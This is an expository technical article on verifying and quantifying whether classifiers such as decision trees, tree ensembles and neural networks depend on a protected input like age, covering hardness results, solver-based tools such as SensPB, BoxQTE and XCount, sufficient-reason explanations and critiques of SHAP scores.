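Two diagrams that agree on all yes-or-no inputs give the same result when the same numbers are substituted for their inputs. If they disagree anywhere, their formulas differ, and substituting random numbers will almost certainly give different results. With 30 inputs and a billion possible numbers for each, the chance of missing a difference is at most 30 in a billion. The method requires that no path check the same input twice, because x would then be multiplied by itself. The same idea works for d-DNNF, with multiplication for "and" and addition for "or".

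This is far more powerful than testing random applicants. A million random applicants would probably miss a program that uses age for only one account number in four billion. If someone writes that program as a free diagram, one random set of numbers will almost certainly expose the difference. A match is still not quite a proof, because it leaves a tiny chance of error.

For unrestricted programs, Rice's theorem implies that even unlimited time is not enough. To see why, take any program Q and let the loan program read a whole number n of any size:

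```
run Q for n steps
if Q has finished and group >= 6: refuse
else: approve
```

Every run of this program ends, and the program depends on age if and only if Q eventually finishes. A checker that always gave the right answer could therefore be used to determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. A bank can avoid this problem by limiting the size of the program's inputs, although the check may still take too long.

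### Why adding up trees makes the question hard

A sum of trees is equivalent to one large tree with a leaf for each compatible combination of leaves from the smaller ones. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) gives the example of a loan model whose three trees have 3, 4 and 2 leaves, for 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 combinations. An applicant aged 40 with an income of 500 and a race code of 1 gets 0.85, 0.70 and 0.72 from the three trees. The total of 2.27 corresponds to a probability of about 0.91, so the model approves the loan. Everyone who reaches the same three leaves gets the same result.

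Comparing all pairs is easy with 24 combinations, but 100 trees with 64 leaves each have about 10^180. Many of these are contradictory, but far too many remain to compare. Naik and colleagues tried merging all the trees of an ensemble into one diagram to count the regions where a factor matters. This worked for only 153 of 3,194 test problems within limits of 30 minutes and 4 gigabytes of memory.

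Clever methods can avoid listing all the combinations, but none is quick in every case. Ahmad and colleagues prove this by turning a standard hard problem into a question about one factor. The hard problem is to decide whether a formula can be true when it consists of m conditions such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". The proof works as follows:

1. Make one tree per condition. It adds 1/(m + 1) to the total if the condition holds and −1 if it fails.
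2. Add a tree that contributes 1/(m + 1) if the factor is true and −1 if it is false.
3. Approve if the total is at least 0.

If all the conditions hold and the factor is true, the total is 1. If any condition fails, the total is at most −1 + m/(m + 1), which is negative. The factor therefore matters exactly when some set of inputs satisfies all m conditions, so a quick way to check whether it matters would also solve the original problem quickly.

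The trees in this proof test up to three inputs each, and Ahmad and colleagues left open whether shallower trees are easier. Varshney and colleagues have since shown that the problem stays hard even if each tree makes only one test. That result also applies to ordinary-looking code, because a points system is a sum of such trees:

```
points = 0
if homeowner: points = points + 15
if employed: points = points + 22
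if has savings: points = points + 38
if has guarantor: points = points + 47
if no missed payments: points = points + 61
if group < 6: points = points + 1
if points >= 100: approve
else: refuse
```

Age matters here only if the other items add up to exactly 99. Only one of their 32 combinations does, which is having savings and no missed payments (38 + 61). If the bank raised the pass mark to 102, the other items would have to add up to 101. No combination does, so the program would no longer depend on age, even though younger applicants would still get the extra point.

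With 60 items instead of five, there are more than 10^18 combinations. If the points are small whole numbers, a checker can avoid trying them all by going through the items one by one and keeping a list of the totals possible so far. In this example, the list never has more than 184 entries. But learned models usually add numbers with many decimal places, so the list can become as long as the list of combinations. Deeper trees also share inputs, so the checker can't treat the trees one at a time.

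### How solvers cope

Hardness results describe the worst case, and many real problems are much easier. Naik and colleagues note that solvers for plain logical formulas routinely handle millions of variables.

Ahmad and colleagues' tool, SensPB, uses self-composition, so it looks for two inputs at once. It first replaces each number with yes-or-no variables. If the trees compare age only with 30 and 50, two variables are enough, "age is below 30" and "age is below 50", with a rule that the first implies the second. Further variables record which nodes each input visits. The solver then has to satisfy these constraints:

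- The two inputs agree on everything except the factor.
- Each input follows the branches that its values require.
- The leaves that one input reaches add up to an approval, and those that the other reaches add up to a refusal.

Arithmetic appears only in the last constraint. Constraints of this kind, sums of yes-or-no variables with fixed weights, are called pseudo-Boolean, and solvers have special techniques for them. Ahmad and colleagues compared their encoding with a more general SMT encoding. They checked each input of each model separately, with a limit of one hour per check. The average times in seconds include these:

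| Model | Trees | Depth | Inputs | SensPB | SMT encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 20 | 5 | 9 | 5.8 | 57.2 |
| Cod-rna | 80 | 4 | 8 | 8.3 | 106 |
| Handwritten digits | 50 | 6 | 784 | 14.9 | over an hour |
| Synthetic data | 200 | 6 | 10 | 16.5 | over an hour |
| IJCNN | 60 | 8 | 23 | 331 | over an hour |
| Higgs | 100 | 8 | 28 | 1,188 | over an hour |

The number of trees predicts running time poorly. The synthetic model has 200 trees but took far less time than the two models of depth 8. SensPB reached the one-hour limit on at least one input for each of those two models. VERITAS, an older tool based on optimisation, found no solution within an hour for the digits or Higgs models and ran out of memory on IJCNN.

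These times are for p = 0.15, so SensPB searched only for pairs in which the probability of approval falls from at least 65% to at most 35%. The times could differ for p = 0, which noninterference requires.

SensPB also rounds the numbers at the leaves, always in the direction that makes a witness pair easier to find. If it finds no pair, none exists, but a pair it reports may not be real. With 100 trees and the precision used in the tests, a total can be off by about 0.1. This is harmless at p = 0.15, where the exact totals must be at least 0.62 from zero. At p = 0, someone should run the model on both inputs to confirm the pair, and raise the precision if the decisions are the same.

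Varshney and colleagues use integer programming for their yes-or-no checks and report substantial improvements over earlier tools. Each yes-or-no variable becomes a 0 or a 1, and each constraint becomes an inequality. Integer programming solvers typically start by allowing fractions, which makes the problem much easier. If this easier problem has no solution, no witness pair exists. Otherwise, the solver picks a variable with a fractional value, tries it as 0 and as 1, and repeats these steps for each case.

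### Comparison with neural networks

In theory, a sum of trees is about as hard to check as a neural network, although learned programs have a reputation for being easier to verify. A network can compute "and", "or" and "not", so it can represent the same difficult formulas. For yes-or-no inputs, finding a witness pair is NP-complete in both cases, which means that a proposed pair is easy to check but nobody knows a quick way to find one.

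*Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) describes Libra, an early certifier for neural networks. An earlier approach, for different fairness criteria, had handled only networks with two hidden units. In the networks Libra checks, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. If we know which units are positive, the network is a weighted sum of its inputs. But n units have 2^n possible patterns of which are positive, so 100 units have about 10^30.

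Urban and colleagues first consider applying to a network the same idea as comparing the leaves of a decision tree. Suppose a network refuses people over 60 who ask for more than 10,000 and approves everyone else. If we ignore age, refusals are possible for amounts above 10,000, and approvals are possible for any amount. The two regions overlap above 10,000, so age matters there. However, finding these regions exactly could require going through every activation pattern of the network.

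Libra reduces this work with abstract interpretation, which follows ranges of values through a calculation instead of single values. Urban and colleagues demonstrate it on a credit network with four hidden units and two inputs, the requested amount and age, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. The user allows at most two units whose state is uncertain, and no range of amounts narrower than 0.25. Libra splits the amounts but never the ages:

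- For amounts from 0 to 0.5, only one unit is uncertain, so Libra accepts the range.
- From 0.5 to 1, all four are uncertain, so Libra splits the range in half.
- From 0.5 to 0.75, two are uncertain, so Libra accepts the range.
- From 0.75 to 1, too many are still uncertain, but the range is already at the minimum width, so Libra sets it aside.

A slower, more precise analysis then works backwards from the decisions in the accepted ranges. It shows that age affects the decision for amounts from 0.54 to 0.75, which is 21% of the input space, but has no effect below 0.54. The top 25% remains undecided. A user with more time can allow narrower ranges or more uncertain units.

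Later certifiers for networks also try to avoid checking most of the patterns. Naik and colleagues mention Fairify, a 2023 tool that removes inactive units before calling a solver. Like Libra, FairQuant (2025) can leave some inputs undecided.

Tree ensembles have an advantage because each test compares one input with a fixed number. This divides the input space into boxes, and everyone in a box gets the same output. A neural network's boundaries can run diagonally, depending on several inputs at once. To test how much the boxes help, Zhao and colleagues adapted FairQuant's approach to tree ensembles. It scaled poorly, and their own method, which uses an SMT solver to search for pairs of boxes, was faster and more effective. Both methods estimate how many inputs the factor affects, which is harder than a yes-or-no check.

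Despite this advantage, some programs are no easier to check than some networks. The four-unit credit network has only 16 patterns, so even the slow method can analyse it completely. SensPB could not finish checking every input of a 60-tree ensemble, even with an hour for each input. A long points system written in Python can be just as hard to check, although anyone can read each line.

A lender that needs a guaranteed answer could restrict the search to single decision trees of moderate size, which would lose some accuracy if the task needs a more complex model. It could also allow any kind of program and reject those that a solver can't certify within a day. That rule is safe if the solver is sound, but it will sometimes reject a program that never uses age.

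## Did the input matter in one particular decision?

A program can depend on age without age affecting every applicant's decision. In the mixed loan program, age made no difference to the applicant with a score of 9, but an applicant in group 7 with a score of 6 would have got the loan if she had been younger. To tell such cases apart in larger programs, researchers look for the parts of an applicant's record that were enough to determine the decision.

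### Sufficient reasons

A set of inputs is a reason for the decision in a particular case if fixing those inputs at the case's values guarantees the same decision, whatever values the other inputs take. The set is a sufficient reason if removing any input from it would stop it from being a reason.

For the applicant with a score of 9, the score alone is a sufficient reason. For the refused applicant in group 7, her score of 6 alone isn't sufficient, because the program approves younger people with that score. Her age group alone isn't sufficient either, because the program approves people in group 7 with a score of 8. Her only sufficient reason contains both inputs.

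A decision can also have several sufficient reasons. Capdevielle and Cifuentes give the example of a decision tree that recommends films based on their duration, rating, year and whether they are historical. It recommends a 90-minute, non-historical film from 2005 with a rating of 0.85 out of 1. This recommendation has two sufficient reasons, the duration with the rating and the duration with the year.

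An input is necessary for a decision if it belongs to every sufficient reason, and relevant if it belongs to at least one. For this film, the duration is necessary, the rating and the year are relevant but not necessary, and the historical genre is irrelevant.

This rule is simpler than their tree but gives the film the same sufficient reasons:

```
if duration <= 120 and (rating >= 0.8 or year >= 2000): recommend
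else: do not recommend
```

The film passes both the rating test and the year test, so it would still be recommended if it failed only one. It would lose the recommendation if its rating were 0.5 and its year were 1990.

### Changing one input

Finding out whether an input is necessary doesn't require listing the sufficient reasons. Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove that an input is necessary for a decision exactly when changing that input alone can change the decision. For age, the proof goes like this:

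1. Suppose changing age alone can never change the decision. Then fixing all the other inputs guarantees it, so they form a reason. Removing inputs from this reason until no more can go leaves a sufficient reason without age, so age is not necessary.
2. Suppose changing age alone can change the decision. Then fixing all the other inputs does not guarantee it, and fixing only some of them guarantees even less. Every sufficient reason must therefore include age, so age is necessary.

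Age is necessary for a decision when the applicant is half of a witness pair. A bank can check this by running the program on the same applicant with only the age group changed, once for each of the other nine groups. This takes little computation if the program runs quickly and the factor has few values. Capdevielle and Cifuentes point out that it works for neural networks too. Certifying a whole network is hard, but checking one applicant takes only a few runs. If the factor has many values, as income does, a checker for a decision tree can try one value from each range between the thresholds in the tree.

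A test for necessity can miss inputs that matter together. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that accepts a case if at least two of three inputs are true. If all three are true, any two of them form a sufficient reason, so all three are relevant but none is necessary.

This matters when the law protects more than one input. Darwiche and Marquis (2021), in *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI*, call a decision biased if changing only protected inputs, one or several at once, can change it. If the film's rating and year were both protected, the recommendation would be biased because changing both could reverse it, even though changing either alone would not. A bank that must ignore age and sex should therefore try every combination of the two.

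### What an auditor can learn from explanations

Some auditors never get to run the program and see only explanations of individual decisions. A theorem by Capdevielle and Cifuentes tells them what they can conclude. For any program and any input, these three statements are equivalent:

- The program depends on the input.
- The input is necessary for at least one case.
- The input is relevant for at least one case.

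If the program depends on the input, there is a witness pair, and the input is necessary for both cases in the pair. A necessary input is also relevant, because there is always at least one sufficient reason. The remaining step is to show that relevance for one case implies dependence.

In the film example, the rating and the 90-minute duration together form a sufficient reason for the recommendation. The duration alone is not sufficient, so some other 90-minute film must get a different result. Under the simple rule, one such film dates from 1990 and has a rating of 0.5. Raising its rating to 0.85 gives it the same duration and rating as the original film, which guarantees a recommendation. The 1990 film with a rating of 0.5 and the same film with a rating of 0.85 are therefore a witness pair.

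A single sufficient reason that includes age thus proves that the program depends on age, even if age made no difference to that applicant. The reason must be minimal, because in the earlier program with a useless age test, a list of every test on an applicant's path would include age although the program doesn't depend on it.

Explanations that leave out age prove much less. Darwiche and Marquis use an admissions program that accepts applicants who meet all of these conditions:

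- They passed the entrance exam or have good grades.
- They passed the exam or come from a rich hometown.
- They passed the exam or have work experience.
- They are first-time applicants or come from a rich hometown.
- They are not first-time applicants, or have good grades or work experience.

Consider a first-time applicant from a rich hometown who passed the exam and has good grades and work experience. There are five sufficient reasons for admitting her, and three of them include the hometown. A college that has to give only one reason could choose "passed the exam, first-time applicant, good grades" and avoid mentioning the hometown. It can't do this for applicants who failed the exam. They need a rich hometown, good grades and work experience to get in, so any sufficient reason for admitting them includes the hometown.

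An auditor who saw one sufficient reason for every possible case would therefore detect any dependence. An auditor who saw only a sample might miss it, but true sufficient reasons are still more informative than random tests. In the mixed loan program, each of the 20 inputs with a score of 6 or 7 has only one sufficient reason, and it includes age. If all 100 inputs are equally common, the chance that 30 random explanations all omit age is about 0.1%, compared with 5% for the 30 random tests described earlier. The random tests do worse because they often compare two age groups on the same side of the boundary, whereas a sufficient reason must hold across all age groups.

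The theorem assumes that all combinations of inputs are admissible. Suppose we again add the flag for applicants near retirement and admit only consistent records. The refused applicant in group 7 now has two sufficient reasons, the score with the age group and the score with the flag. Age is relevant even though there is still no witness pair, so relevance reveals a use of age that the definition of dependence misses. But the flag is also relevant, although the program never reads it.

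### The cost of finding relevant inputs

A decision can have far too many sufficient reasons to list, but in a decision tree there is a quick way to find the relevant inputs without listing them. For each leaf with a different decision, the checker notes which inputs keep the case out of that leaf. Written as a tree, the simple film rule has two leaves that reject:

| Leaf | Inputs that keep the film out |
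|---|---|
| Duration over 120 | duration |
| Duration up to 120, rating below 0.8, year before 2000 | rating, year |

A reason must fix at least one input from each row, because otherwise the film could change so that it reaches that row's leaf. This gives the two sufficient reasons from before. To find all relevant inputs, the checker deletes any row that contains all the inputs of another row and at least one more. The inputs that remain are exactly the relevant ones, and any input that is alone in a row is necessary. The running time is at most proportional to the number of inputs times the square of the tree's size.

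This shortcut can fail for free binary decision diagrams. Their paths can merge, so even a small diagram may have an enormous number of paths to a rejection. Huang and colleagues prove that deciding whether an input is relevant is NP-complete for these diagrams, so there is probably no quick method. Capdevielle and Cifuentes list the question as open for ordered diagrams, which is surprising because it is easy to check whether an ordered diagram depends on an input at all.

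### Describing every case that ignores the factor

Instead of examining applicants one at a time, Darwiche and Marquis derive a formula that describes everyone for whom the factor makes no difference. For a program Δ with yes-or-no inputs that is true when it approves, they use the universal quantifier ∀:

> ∀X·Δ = (Δ with X true) and (Δ with X false).

An applicant satisfies this formula if the program approves them for both values of X. To ignore several inputs, one applies the quantifier for each in turn.

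Their example is a program that approves a loan if all three of these conditions hold:

- The applicant owns a home or has a high income.
- The applicant has never defaulted or has a guarantor.
- The applicant has never defaulted or has a high income.

To find who gets a loan regardless of past defaults and home ownership, we can delete those inputs from the conditions, because "A or B" is true regardless of A only if B is true. This leaves "high income" (twice) and "guarantor", so the answer is everyone with a high income and a guarantor.

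If we delete defaults and guarantors instead, nothing remains of the second condition, so nobody can meet it. Every approval therefore depends on at least one of these two inputs. But some refusals depend on neither. Applying the same method to the conditions for a refusal shows that the program refuses anyone who has neither a home nor a high income, regardless of defaults or guarantors.

Removing the applicants whose decisions did not depend on the input leaves a description of those whose decisions did. The loan program approves eight of the 16 possible applicants. Four of these have both a guarantor and a high income, so past defaults make no difference to their approval. The other four would lose the loan if they had defaulted. In the admissions program, six of the 12 kinds of applicant who get in would be rejected if they did not come from a rich hometown.

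Deleting inputs is fast even for a long list of conditions. But it can still be hard to find out whether anyone fits the resulting description of affected applicants, because that means determining whether the program depends on the factor at all.

### Scores based on Shapley values

Many explanation tools give each input a score instead of listing reasons. The best known is SHAP, released in 2017, which uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP treats the inputs as the team. Let v(S) be the program's average output when the inputs in the set S have the case's values and the others vary. With n inputs, the score of input i is

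> the sum, over all sets S without i, of |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S with i) − v(S)).

This is equivalent to fixing the inputs one by one in a random order and averaging how much the expected output changes when input i is fixed.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, argue that these scores can be seriously misleading. One of their counterexamples has two inputs that can be 0 or 1, and is equivalent to this program:

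```
if x1 = 1: output 1
else if x2 = 1: output 1.5
else: output -0.5
```

Consider the case where both inputs are 1. Since x1 is 1, the output is 1 whatever x2 is. The only sufficient reason is x1, so x1 is necessary and x2 is irrelevant. If all four combinations are equally likely, the averages are:

| Inputs fixed at 1 | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.75 |
| x1 | 1 |
| x2 | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

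Fixing x1 first raises the average by 0.25, and fixing it second lowers it by 0.25, so its score is 0 even though x1 is necessary. Fixing x2 first raises the average by 0.5, and fixing it second changes nothing, so its score is 0.25 even though x2 is irrelevant.

The score of x2 comes entirely from cases where x1 is 0, but x1 is not 0 in this case. Meanwhile, x1 has a score of zero only because two effects happen to cancel exactly. If the program returned 2 instead of 1.5, x1 would score −0.19 and x2 would score 0.31, so x2, the irrelevant input, would still have the larger score.

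The same thing can happen with yes-or-no decisions. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no inputs, with all input combinations equally likely. They compared the size of the scores, ignoring the sign:

| Mismatch | Functions with at least one such case | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant input has a non-zero score | 99.7% | 75% |
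| An irrelevant input outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10% |
| A relevant input has a score of zero | 11.9% | 4% |
| An irrelevant input has the highest score | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The worst mismatches are therefore rare in this collection. But most of these functions are unlike anything a learning algorithm would produce, so the percentages may not apply to real programs.

### Which average?

*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) calls the two common ways to calculate v(S) marginal and conditional. In the marginal version, the other inputs vary as they do in the whole population, while in the conditional version they vary as they do among people who share the fixed values.

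Suppose a program approves a case if x1 is 1 and never reads x2, but x2 always equals x1 in the data. Half the cases have both inputs at 1. If we fix x2 at 1, the conditional average rises from 0.5 to 1, because every case with x2 = 1 also has x1 = 1. Each input then gets a score of 0.25. The marginal average stays at 0.5 with x2 fixed at 1, so x2 scores 0 and x1 scores 0.5.

If a program never uses an input, fixing that input can't change any marginal average, so the input's marginal score is 0 in every case. An exact, non-zero marginal score therefore proves that the program depends on the input somewhere. A non-zero conditional score doesn't prove this, because the input may only be correlated with one that the program uses. Switching versions doesn't resolve the counterexample above, because its inputs are independent and both versions give the same scores.

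### Replies and corrections

Létoffé and colleagues quote a defence of SHAP on the grounds that researchers have used it extensively, it has contributed to significant discoveries, and its original paper had more than 34,000 citations by May 2025. Other researchers suggest that experts in the field should check the scores. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity can't establish rigour and that experts are likely to make mistakes with complex models.

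A better defence of the scores is that they may be useful for dividing up the difference between the case's output and the average output. They always add up to this difference, which is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 in the counterexample. But they don't show whether age changed an applicant's decision, which we can check by running the program with other ages.

The critics have also changed their view of what is wrong. In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called the use of Shapley values for explanation fundamentally flawed. *The Explanation Game* (2025) instead traces the problem to the averages that go into Shapley's formula and keeps the formula itself. It replaces each average with a value v(S), which is 1 if fixing the inputs in S guarantees the decision and 0 otherwise. With this change, x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0 in the counterexample. For the recommended film, the duration scores 2/3, the rating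 and the year 1/6 each, and the genre 0.

With this correction, an input scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant, so calculating the scores is at least as hard as finding the relevant inputs. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that no score with this property can be quick to compute for all programs, because deciding whether an input is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifier.

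Létoffé and colleagues therefore estimate the corrected scores with a tool called nuSHAP. They compared its rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few inputs. The average overlap ranged from 0 for images of handwritten digits to 0.84 for a small dataset about irises, so their conclusion that the two rankings are essentially uncorrelated seems too strong.

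For complex models, nuSHAP uses only a sample of cases to check whether a set of inputs guarantees the decision. Suppose the sample for the mixed loan program contains no older applicants with a score of 6. For an applicant in group 5 with a score of 6, the score alone then seems to guarantee approval. Age therefore gets a corrected score of 0, even though the program would have refused the same applicant in group 6.

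## How much does the input matter across all decisions?

A program counts as dependent on age whether it uses age for one account number in four billion or for half of all applicants. A bank that finds such a dependence will want to know how many people it affects, for example to decide how many past decisions to review.

How much an input matters across all decisions depends on both the code and the distribution of inputs, which specifies how common each combination of inputs is. The mixed loan program uses age only at scores of 6 and 7. If all ten scores are equally common, age can change the decision for 20% of applicants. The figure might be 2% for a bank that mostly attracts people with excellent credit, and 60% for a lender that specialises in middling credit. Counting every combination of inputs equally also assumes a distribution, and rarely a realistic one.

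### Counting the affected cases

Capdevielle and Cifuentes define an input's usefulness score as the number of cases for which the input is necessary, meaning that changing it alone can change the decision. The score is 0 exactly when the program does not depend on the input.

It is easier to count the cases where the input makes no difference and subtract them:

> usefulness = all cases − cases approved for every value of the input − cases refused for every value of the input.

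Each of the two subtracted numbers is a model count, the number of inputs that satisfy a formula. The mixed program approves all ten age groups at scores of 8 to 10 (30 inputs) and refuses all ten at scores of 1 to 5 (50 inputs). The usefulness score of age is therefore 100 − 30 − 50 = 20.

For a decision tree with yes-or-no inputs, the running time is at most proportional to the square of the tree's size. To count the cases that the tree approves for both values of a factor:

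1. Make two copies of the tree, one with the factor fixed at true and one with it fixed at false.
2. Attach the second copy to every approving leaf of the first. A case now reaches an approving leaf at the end only if both copies approve it.
3. Discard contradictory paths. With n inputs, a leaf whose path tests d different inputs covers 2^(n − d) cases, so add up these numbers for the approving leaves.

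The count for refusals works the same way. Two copies are enough for a factor with ten values, because the mixed program compares the group only with 6.

Capdevielle and Cifuentes tried the score on public datasets about house prices in California, bicycle hire, and incomes in the United States census (Adult Income). They divided the numerical inputs into three to six bins of equal width and trained 20 trees for each number of bins, with 300 to 900 leaves per tree. The experiments took less than ten minutes in total on a laptop. The top-ranked input was usually the one other analysts of the same data considered most important, such as median income for house prices and the hour of the day for bicycle hire.

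They then compared the rankings with those from SHAP, the tool based on Shapley values, using the trees with six bins. The table gives the average number of inputs that appear near the top of both rankings:

| Part of the ranking | House prices | Bicycle hire | Adult Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Top 3 | 3 | 2.7 | 2.85 |
| Top 5 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Top 7 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 6.25 |

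On Adult Income, SHAP always ranked the relationship column first, while the usefulness score always ranked capital gain first. Capdevielle and Cifuentes suggest that the usefulness ranking may be better, because capital gain is the most important input according to their reading of the literature. But that literature is about which inputs predict income well, and a particular tree may use them differently.

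The disagreement may instead come from how the two methods treat rare values. A case counts towards usefulness if *any* value of the input would change the decision. Suppose a tree predicts a high income for everyone with a large capital gain. Capital gain is then useful for every case that the tree assigns a low income, even though few people have such a gain. SHAP averages over the people in the data, so rare values carry little weight.

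The scores also depend on the tree and on the bins. In the bicycle data, the actual and the perceived temperature carry similar information. Their scores varied widely across the 20 trees, probably because some trees used one and some the other. In the house-price data, average household size rose to second place when there were only three bins, apparently because the location bins were too coarse to identify wealthy neighbourhoods.

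### How much the decision reveals

Teuber and Beckert begin with conditional vulnerability, a measure from computer security. It is the probability V that someone who sees the decision and all the other inputs can guess the secret input in one try. Suppose there are three equally likely passwords, and an attacker enters one at random. A third of the time the entry is correct, and the attacker then knows the password. Otherwise two candidates remain, and a guess between them is right half the time. V is therefore 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

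For a loan program, the guesser sees the score and the decision and tries to guess the age group. The best guess is always the most probable group, so

> V = the sum, over all u and d, of the largest value of Pr[G = g, U = u, D = d] for any group g,

where G is the group, U stands for the other inputs and D is the decision. Suppose these other inputs are independent of the group, and all values are equally common. Write |G| for the number of groups and |U| for the number of values of the other inputs. Each combination of g and u then has probability 1/(|G| × |U|). For a given score and decision, a guess can be right for only one group, so every pair of score and decision that the program can produce adds exactly this amount. With N such pairs, V = N/(|G| × |U|).

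Even a blind guess among ten groups is right 10% of the time, so V is not yet a good measure of fairness. Teuber and Beckert therefore define the fairness spread S for programs with two possible decisions. For each value of the other inputs, they subtract the worst-treated group's approval probability from the best-treated group's. S is the average of these differences, weighted by how common each value is.

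In a program without randomness, the difference is 1 if two groups get different decisions and 0 if all groups get the same one. S is then the share of applicants whose decision would be different in some other group. It follows from V in three steps:

1. At a score where age makes no difference, the program can produce one decision. At a score where age matters, it can produce two. The number of possible decisions is therefore 1 plus the difference just defined.
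2. If all groups are equally common, each possible decision at score u adds Pr[U = u]/|G| to V.
3. Adding this up over all scores gives V = (1 + S)/|G|, so

> S = |G| × V − 1.

Teuber and Beckert apply this to the two loan programs and to a third that decides by age alone, for example by approving groups 0 to 5 and refusing the rest. With ten groups and ten equally common scores, the results are:

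| Program | Possible pairs of score and decision | V | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age-only | 20 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Score-only | 10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Mixed | 12 | 0.12 | 0.2 |

The age-only program can produce both decisions at every score, while the score-only program can produce only one at each score. The mixed program can produce both at scores of 6 and 7. When all inputs are equally common, S is the usefulness score divided by the number of inputs, so the mixed program has an S of 20/100.

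Unlike the usefulness score, S can account for how common each score is. If 30% of applicants have a score of 6 or 7, V rises to 1.3/10 = 0.13 and S to 0.3. Teuber and Beckert computed this with counterSharp, a tool that translates C programs into logical formulas and counts their solutions. The counting formula requires equally common inputs, so they wrapped the program in a larger one that converts a number from 1 to 100 into a score, with 30 of the numbers giving a 6 or 7. The tool found 130 possible pairs, so V is 130/(10 × 100) = 0.13. Each of these analyses took less than three seconds.

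S can also measure a dependence that doesn't show up in approval rates, as in the earlier program that grants small loans to one gender and large loans to the other. Suppose requests are evenly spread from 1 to 10 units, and the program approves requests for up to T units from one gender and requests for more than 10 − T units from the other. The approval rates are equal for any T, but S is 1 if T is 5, because the decision then depends on gender for every amount. S is 0.6 if T is 3 or 7, and 0 if T is 0 or 10, when the program refuses or approves everyone.

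### When one group is rare

Teuber and Beckert calculate V as if all groups were equally common, even when they are not. This differs from security practice, where an attacker who knows some passwords are more popular than others will use that knowledge.

To see what would go wrong otherwise, suppose 980 of 1,000 applicants belong to a majority and 20 to a minority, and that they are alike in every other way. A program approves half of the majority by lottery and refuses the whole minority. The best guess from the decision alone is "majority" for every approved applicant, and also for every refused one, since 490 of the 510 refused applicants belong to the majority. That guess is right for 980 of the 1,000 applicants, so V is 0.98. If the program instead puts everyone through the same lottery, the best guess is still always "majority" and V is still 0.98, so V cannot distinguish a program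 that excludes the minority from one that treats everyone alike.

With equally common groups, V is 0.75 for the first program and 0.5 for the second, so S is 0.5 for the first and 0 for the second. The problem also occurs without lotteries. If a program approves the whole majority and refuses the whole minority, its decisions reveal everyone's group, but V only rises from 0.98 to 1.

S does not depend on the sizes of the groups. Teuber and Beckert consider this an advantage, since discrimination is no more acceptable against 10% of the population than against 50%. But it also means that S doesn't show how many people the program harms. In the mixed program, S counts the younger applicants who benefit from their age as well as the older ones who lose. If groups 6 to 9 make up 40% of applicants, the program refuses 8% of all applicants because of their age. If they make up 1%, it refuses 0.2%.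 S is 0.2 in both cases. This version of S also assumes that age and score are independent, but a causal model can remove that assumption.

### Counting for tree ensembles

Finding even one witness pair can be hard for a sum of many trees, and counting the affected cases is harder. Two recent tools attempt to count them.

The first is BoxQTE, which Zhao and colleagues published in December 2025. It measures the share of the input space where changing the factor leaves the decision unchanged. An ensemble divides the inputs into boxes, and BoxQTE compares them. Suppose the model approves everyone in a box with incomes from 300 to 600 and race codes 0 and 1, but refuses everyone in a box with incomes from 400 to 900 and race codes 2 to 4. If the boxes agree on all other inputs, race affects the decision for incomes from 400 to 600. An SMT solver searches for such pairs of boxes, and BoxQTE adds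 up the affected regions without counting any part twice.

If the search stops early, it still gives a range for the share of the input space that is unaffected. Suppose BoxQTE has finished checking boxes that make up 80% of the input space and found that 5% of the space is affected. The unaffected share must then be between 75% and 95%, depending on the unchecked 20%. The tool starts with the largest boxes because they narrow this range fastest. In one test, the range was 1.4 percentage points wide after 250 seconds, compared with 60.5 points without this ordering.

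BoxQTE found that age affected decisions in 8.2% of the input space for a model of bank customers, 0.36% for a model of census incomes and 0.04% for a model of credit risk. Random tests would rarely land in a region as small as the last one. The best of four existing testing tools found 1,930 affected cases there in an hour, while BoxQTE mapped the region and drew almost a million affected cases from it in 32 seconds.

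These percentages are shares of the input space, where an income of 900 counts as much as an income of 30, regardless of how many people earn each. The region that makes up 0.04% of the space could contain no real applicants or a large share of them.

The second tool is XCount, which Naik and colleagues published in May 2026. It counts regions, which are the combinations of results from all the threshold tests in the ensemble. A region is sensitive if changing the factor can move the ensemble's total by more than a gap the user chooses. The user also limits how many of the factor's threshold tests may change result.

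XCount splits the problem by pairs of settings for the factor, such as "under 30" and "30 to 50". Fixing a pair makes many tree branches unreachable, so XCount removes them. It then subtracts each tree's output under one setting from its output under the other, adds up the differences and finds the regions where the sum exceeds the gap.

The same region can turn up in several of these subproblems. For instance, a middle-aged applicant's total might change both if she were younger and if she were older. Simply adding up the counts would include her region twice, so XCount estimates the total from a random sample:

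1. For each new subproblem, remove from the sample any regions that this subproblem also contains, and then draw a fresh sample of its regions.
2. If the sample gets too large, discard each region in it with a probability of one half, and halve the sampling rate from then on.
3. At the end, divide the size of the sample by the sampling rate.

The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. Naik and colleagues prove that the estimate is within a factor of 1 ± ε of the true count with probability at least 1 − δ. They set both to 0.1, which limits the sample to about 6,600 regions, however many there are. Where they could compute the exact count with another tool, 99% of the estimates were within 10% of it.

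If BoxQTE finishes and finds no affected region, this proves noninterference, provided the solver and the translation of the model are correct. An estimate of zero from XCount does not prove it, because XCount's guarantee allows occasional failures.

| | BoxQTE | XCount |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Share of the input space | Number of regions |
| Error | None if it finishes, otherwise a guaranteed range | Within 10%, with at least 90% probability |
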